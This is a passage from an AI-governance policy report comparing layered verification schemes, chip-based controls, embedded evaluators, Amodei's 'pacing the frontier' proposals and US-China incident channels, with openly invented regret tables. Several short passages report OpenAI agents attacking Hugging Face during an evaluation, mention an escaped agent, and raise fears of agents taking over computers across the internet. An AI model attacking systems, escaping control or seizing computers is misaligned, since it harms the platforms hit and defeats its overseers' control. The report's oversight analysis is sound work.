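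Ansari proposes building these arrangements in layers, starting with domestic regulation. The model for the first layer is the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries, without a formal treaty, adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Bilateral enforcement would come next, followed by a treaty with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear controls developed in a similar order, with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union coming before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

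The order makes sense because each layer can use what the previous one built. A country that already registers its large data centres, for example, can show those records to inspectors. But the treaty layer may come too late. Ansari estimates that control over chipmaking could weaken enough to end the opportunity by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. If a programme began now and followed CNAS's timetable, secure chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. They would miss the earlier date and, at the slowest, arrive only about a year before the later one.

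Ansari wants governments to fund the research and agree on standards for chip registers and customer checks while they build the first layer. Ansari also advises against passing laws that rely on the more advanced mechanisms before they exist, because an unenforceable rule damages the regulator's credibility. The scheme leaves out which governments and companies would support each layer, which may matter more than whether the technology is ready.

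### Can anyone verify compliance without special chips?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes sets out how different layers of control (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) could each reduce five threats from open-weight models. These layers all operate at once, whereas Ansari's layers are stages of international cooperation.

| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions | Liability |
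|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of safety training | Signed logs of training, limits on unlogged work | Tests before release and after changes | Compulsory red-teaming | Suppliers of altered models pay for defects |
| Copying a model's abilities | Protected hardware for the weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registers of models' origins | Claims over intellectual property |
| Secret large-scale use | Attestation | Monitoring of use | Audits and reporting | Hosts are liable |
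| Evasion of export controls | Location checks | None listed | Customs enforcement | Penalties for suppliers |
| Misuse on a large scale | Limits on unlogged work | Filters on replies | Safety standards and incident reports | Criminal and civil cases |

According to Gomes, no layer deals with every threat. For example, liability gives a company a financial reason to be careful but does little to deter someone with no business to lose. He also makes the stronger claim that without verification in hardware "the other layers rest on an unverifiable foundation".

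He would begin with three rules for chips that have the necessary security features. Training runs above a certain size would produce a signed record. The most capable models could run only in attested copies, so nobody could duplicate them without permission. Chips would also have to report their compliance regularly, and would lose some capability if they didn't.

The second rule would clearly restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes says these rules would not restrict training or deployment. If every copy of a leading model needed permission, a developer couldn't publish its weights for anyone to run. The rules would effectively close the largest models while keeping smaller ones open.

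The first rule would also miss the threat at the top of his table. Gomes stresses that removing a model's safety training takes very little computation, but the rule would log only runs above a size threshold. To catch such changes, chips would have to log small runs too, and people would have to use chips with the logging function. Many wouldn't, since older chips and home computers can run the same software.

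Baker and colleagues give good reason to doubt that everything else depends on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, and only the first relies on functions built into AI chips. Two others use separate devices. Network taps would record data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things such as power use. Inspectors could then compare the results with what the owner had declared. Some of these devices could work with existing chips.

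The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblowers could report violations, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for secret projects. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready because they need little new technology. The layers that use chips and other devices are less reliable for now, because it will probably be possible to circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress.

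Whistleblowing works best when a violation needs many people. Suppose 200 staff understand the purpose of a secret training project, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87 per cent. With 20 staff, it falls to 18 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that people decide independently. In practice, a government running a secret project would pick loyal staff and might threaten their families. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on how well people can lie. Intelligence agencies may find more, but they can rarely show other countries how they know.

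Inspectors can also visit data centres to count the machines or confirm that a cluster is still disconnected, but they can't be at every site at once.

Gomes's claim is therefore too broad. Even before special chips exist, people could verify with moderate confidence that a state had no large secret project. The claim is more convincing when rivals need a precise figure and want to keep their code private. To show that a run used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 1.1 × 10^26, a developer would have to open its records to inspectors or produce signed measurements from equipment that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip functions to eventually give the smallest margin of error.

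Hardware also depends on people whose trustworthiness can't be verified. Owners can trust what a chip reports only if they trust the people who oversee its design and production, test it and distribute it. Aarne and Petrie expect flexHEGs to need an international body that sets the design and oversees production. Factory machines might be unable to make a different security processor without authorization from the body's representative. A second organisation would test the finished processors, and the body would distribute devices to customers at random so that a saboteur couldn't choose who received a faulty batch.

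Aarne and Petrie also assume that once someone detects an attack on the system, other states will retaliate strongly enough to deter the next one, and chips cannot provide that retaliation.

### What pacing the frontier would require

The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay, which links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet.

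He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator who can read the training code and talk to the engineers will learn much more than they could from a chip. Evaluators need no new hardware, but they do need the company's consent or a law.

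In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines principles for American legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing in general. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

A limit on how fast AI systems develop their successors would be particularly hard to check in hardware. A meter could measure the computation used for experiments, but not whether a person or an AI system had designed them. An evaluator inside the company could find out by reading the logs and asking who had chosen the experiments.

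Amodei had earlier proposed a rule much like the 10^26 rule. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wanted to require third-party tests for models above a compute threshold and to let the government block unsafe releases. The main difference is that his rule would apply before release, while the checkpoint applies during training.

A rule on releases wouldn't cover models still being tested internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some people still think that controlling releases is enough. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI models to drugs, which companies develop freely in laboratories but can't sell until they pass tests, and supports continued investment in computing power. A rule of this kind would be much easier to enforce, because releases are public and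 nobody has to search for hidden training runs.

Karpf and Mowshowitz disagree with Amodei about who should set the rule and how strict it should be, so better measurement of compute would satisfy neither of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might suggest a limit that suited it, even if its concern was sincere. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low.

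The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on something much more modest: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both set up at their summit in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

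When the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, they didn't specify which incidents would call for its use or what information they would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and to employ technical staff to handle the reports. An incident channel is therefore almost entirely an institutional measure. For example, if OpenAI didn't have to report an escaped agent to the US government, officials might have nothing to pass on to China.

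| Aim | What would check it | Need for verification by chips |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Contracts or a law giving access | None |
| Common safety standards in democratic countries | Evaluators and regulators | None |
| Limits on the pace of progress at home | Evaluators, company records and cloud records | Small |
| Warnings about incidents between the US and China | Domestic reporting duties and an agreed trigger | None |
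| Sharing of testing methods | Meetings between experts | None |
| A US–China limit on large training runs | Inspections, staff interviews, intelligence, and counts of computation | Large if the limit has to be precise |

Only the last aim gives a strong reason to develop verification in chips, and neither government has agreed to it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the summit's results might be close to the most the current relationship would allow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

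Amodei's plan makes that suspicion harder to overcome, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation. The two aims also conflict in practice, because American chips with built-in meters can't measure training in China if the United States won't sell them there. Chinese-made and smuggled chips would need meters too. A government that expected to negotiate a limit on training might therefore prefer to sell China some metered chips, but this would leave China with more computing power if the negotiations failed.

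### An invented comparison of the approaches

The regret method from the start of this report can show when combining the approaches is worthwhile. The numbers in the table below are invented. They are losses out of ten, counting both harm from AI and the cost of the policy, so lower is better. In future A, dangerous AI needs vast amounts of compute. In future B, it becomes cheap to build. In future C, the risks stay modest.

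| Policy | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly chips | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Mainly models | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Mainly institutions and resilience | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Layered | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Chip controls do best in A but very badly in B, where attackers don't need many chips. Model-level controls are mediocre in both dangerous futures, because developers can be careless in A and people can alter published models in B. Institutions and resilience do best in B and C, since stronger hospitals and power grids are useful whatever happens, but they struggle with a sudden disaster in A.

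The lowest losses in the three futures are 2, 4 and 1. Layering has losses of 3, 5 and 4, so its regrets are 1, 1 and 3. It isn't the best policy in any future, but it has the smallest maximum regret of the four policies.

That result depends on the loss assigned to layering in C, where most of it is unnecessary. If that loss rose from 4 to 5, layering would tie with model-level control, whose largest regret is 4. If it rose to 6, layering's regret would be 5 and model-level control would win. Someone who expects chip controls to lead to permanent surveillance, or compliance costs to drive out small developers, could accept every other number in the table and still reject layering.

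Ruling out A has a larger effect. Institutions and resilience would then be the best policy in both remaining futures, with zero regret. So by these numbers, someone who is sure that dangerous AI will soon be cheap should spend nothing on chip controls. Most of the evidence about algorithmic progress and open-weight models bears on whether that confidence is reasonable. Someone who only thinks A is unlikely still has to decide whether to keep it in the table.

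If all three futures were equally likely, layering and institutions would tie with an average loss of 4, while chips and models would each average 5. Layering is the best choice only for someone who cares more about avoiding the worst mistake than about the average.

### The case against layering

Layering costs more than any single approach if a government does each part properly. The government has to pay for inspectors, testers, secure hardware and better public defences, and developers have to deal with all of them. A large company can hire a department for this, but a start-up may not be able to. Gomes, who supports layers, warns that too many requirements could push users towards systems that nobody governs. The extra cost could then reduce safety as well as output. A government with a fixed budget might also end up with four weak layers instead of two good ones.

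Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share it. Under the 10^26 rule, a cloud company might notice that a customer was approaching the limit and assume that the regulator knew. The regulator might be waiting for the evaluator's report, while the evaluator assumed that no run could continue without a licence. The run would then go ahead even though each organisation had done its own job. The Megaspeed case was somewhat similar, because a manufacturer, two governments and a cloud company each held part of the information about the missing processors. A law can reduce the problem by naming one agency that must decide within a fixed time, although the whole system can then fail if that agency does.

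The most serious objection to layering these approaches is that they may fail together. Suppose inspections, chip records and a whistleblower programme each miss 40 per cent of violations. If their failures were independent, only about 6 per cent of violations would escape all three. But if a hostile government blocked the inspectors, falsified the records and silenced the staff in one case in five, about 21 per cent could escape all three, even though each method still missed 40 per cent overall. Adding a fourth method would hardly help if the same government controlled it.

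In the invented table, layering has a loss of 3 in future A only because each part compensates for failures in the others. If the parts failed together and the loss rose to 7, layering would have a regret of 5 and would again do worse than model-level control.

Even without a hostile government, the meter, the test and the penalty in the 10^26 rule can all fail together, because they apply only above the limit. A dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP would avoid all three, and a better meter or a stricter test wouldn't change that. A government would do better to add a measure with a different trigger, such as requiring large developers to report dangerous behaviour in a model of any size. Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how a model was trained, so it would still work if everyone had misjudged how much computation a dangerous model needs.
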